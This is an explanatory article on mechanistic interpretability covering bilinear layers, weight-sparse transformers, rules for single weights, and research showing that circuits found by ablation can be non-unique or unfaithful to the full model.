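Each eₘ is a direction in the inputs, and λₘ gives the size and sign of its effect. Exclusive-or has only one term, with direction (1, −1)/√2 and λ = 2. If a few terms account for most of the output, an analyst needs to interpret only those directions.

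Pearce and colleagues found such structure in toy tasks, image classifiers and language models. They also report that bilinear layers perform competitively with standard ones, so the loss of accuracy seems small. An earlier paper on the method, *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), found that weight decay and noise during training made the directions easier to interpret. However, the simple formula applies to only one layer. Two bilinear layers in a row produce products of four inputs, and ten produce products of 1,024, so an analyst still has to work out how the layers combine.

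### Transformers with few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made transformers easier to read by removing most of their connections. After each training step, they set all but the largest values in each weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark.

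For each task, they searched for a circuit, the smallest set of units that could perform the task with all other units fixed at their average values. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. In an early MLP layer, one neuron is active for both single and double opening quotation marks, while another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which raises the score of the matching closing mark.

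Gao and colleagues found a weakness in the model by studying another circuit. To detect whether a list is inside another list, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and checks whether the average is high enough. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists incorrectly, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, so the finding applied beyond the one sparse model.

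The main disadvantage of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues found it difficult to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and do not expect them to match the best models. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao accepts the "terrible cost" in computing power because setting weights to zero is a straightforward way to rule out interference.

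To study existing models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with linear maps between its hidden units and those of an ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and transferred that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) also aims to extract circuits from ordinary trained transformers.

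A small circuit still describes only one task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether single weights have a simple role across all texts. They set one weight in an MLP layer to zero and recorded where the predictions changed most. A language model then proposed rules to describe these places, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost accuracy, and restoring it only where the rule did not apply recovered at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of all tokens.

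The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights with a successful rule. The last column counts only weights whose rule worked reliably across ten further samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Reliable on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Ordinary, short stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
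| Ordinary, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Sparse training clearly helps, but even in sparse models most nonzero weights have no reliable rule. The paper's abstract gives a higher range of 12% to 31%. The percentages also vary by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the rules, although the order of the four models stays the same. Unlike a regression coefficient, a rule describes only when a weight matters, not the direction or size of its effect.

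### Several circuits for one behaviour

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), by Méloux and colleagues, examines whether explanations of this kind are identifiable. They may not be, even when the network is fully known. Suppose x is 0 or 1, two hidden units h₁ and h₂ both equal x, and the output is the smaller of 1 and h₁ + h₂. The output always equals x, and it still does if we delete either hidden unit. A search for the smallest circuit therefore has two equally correct answers.

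More seriously, deleting units can create a circuit that the original model did not use. Suppose one unit adds 5 to the score of "is" after a male name and another subtracts 5, so they cancel out. Deleting the second leaves a circuit that predicts "is" after male names, although the full model does not behave this way.

In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) replicated the work on sparse transformers and found evidence of this problem. Like Gao and colleagues, he usually found smaller circuits in sparse models. But he also found circuits for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 units were enough for more than 95% accuracy on this task, compared with about ten for choosing the correct pronoun, "he" or "she".

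Circuits for a real task could also behave differently from the full model. The task was to choose the pronoun that matched the first of two names in a prompt. Drori searched for circuits using only prompts with one male and one female name, where choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name works equally well. He ran the search 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs produced circuits that met his standard for accuracy. Many of these circuits almost always failed when both names had the same gender, although the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% on such prompts.

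Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, propose treating a circuit as an estimate from data. Many methods select a circuit by measuring how much the output changes when one component changes. Méloux and colleagues found that this effect varies widely between inputs, and that fast approximations of it add further error. As a result, small changes in the data or the settings can produce very different circuits. They want researchers to routinely report how stable their circuits are.

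This would bring circuits closer to regression coefficients, which come with standard errors. An analyst has more reason to trust a connection that appears in 95 of 100 circuits from resampled data than one that appears in 50. But stability is not enough by itself, because a search may return the same unfaithful circuit every time. It may also select each of the two interchangeable units above in only half the runs, even though both work.

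Drori attributes the problems he found to the search for circuits, and his results do not show that sparse training is a mistake. He replaced deleted units with zeros because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used average values, which he thinks may be more faithful. Gao and colleagues also showed that deleting only the circuit's units severely damages performance on the task, and their correct prediction about long lists is better evidence than a small circuit alone. They acknowledge that replacing units with averages is an imperfect test.

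A commenter on Drori's post suggests a stricter test: deleting random or deliberately chosen subsets of the units outside the circuit instead of all of them at once. In the example with "is", the unit that subtracts 5 would sometimes remain, and the false circuit would then fail. The circuits h₁ and h₂ would both pass, because each gives the right output whether or not the other is present. That network does contain two circuits for the same behaviour, so a complete explanation has to include both.
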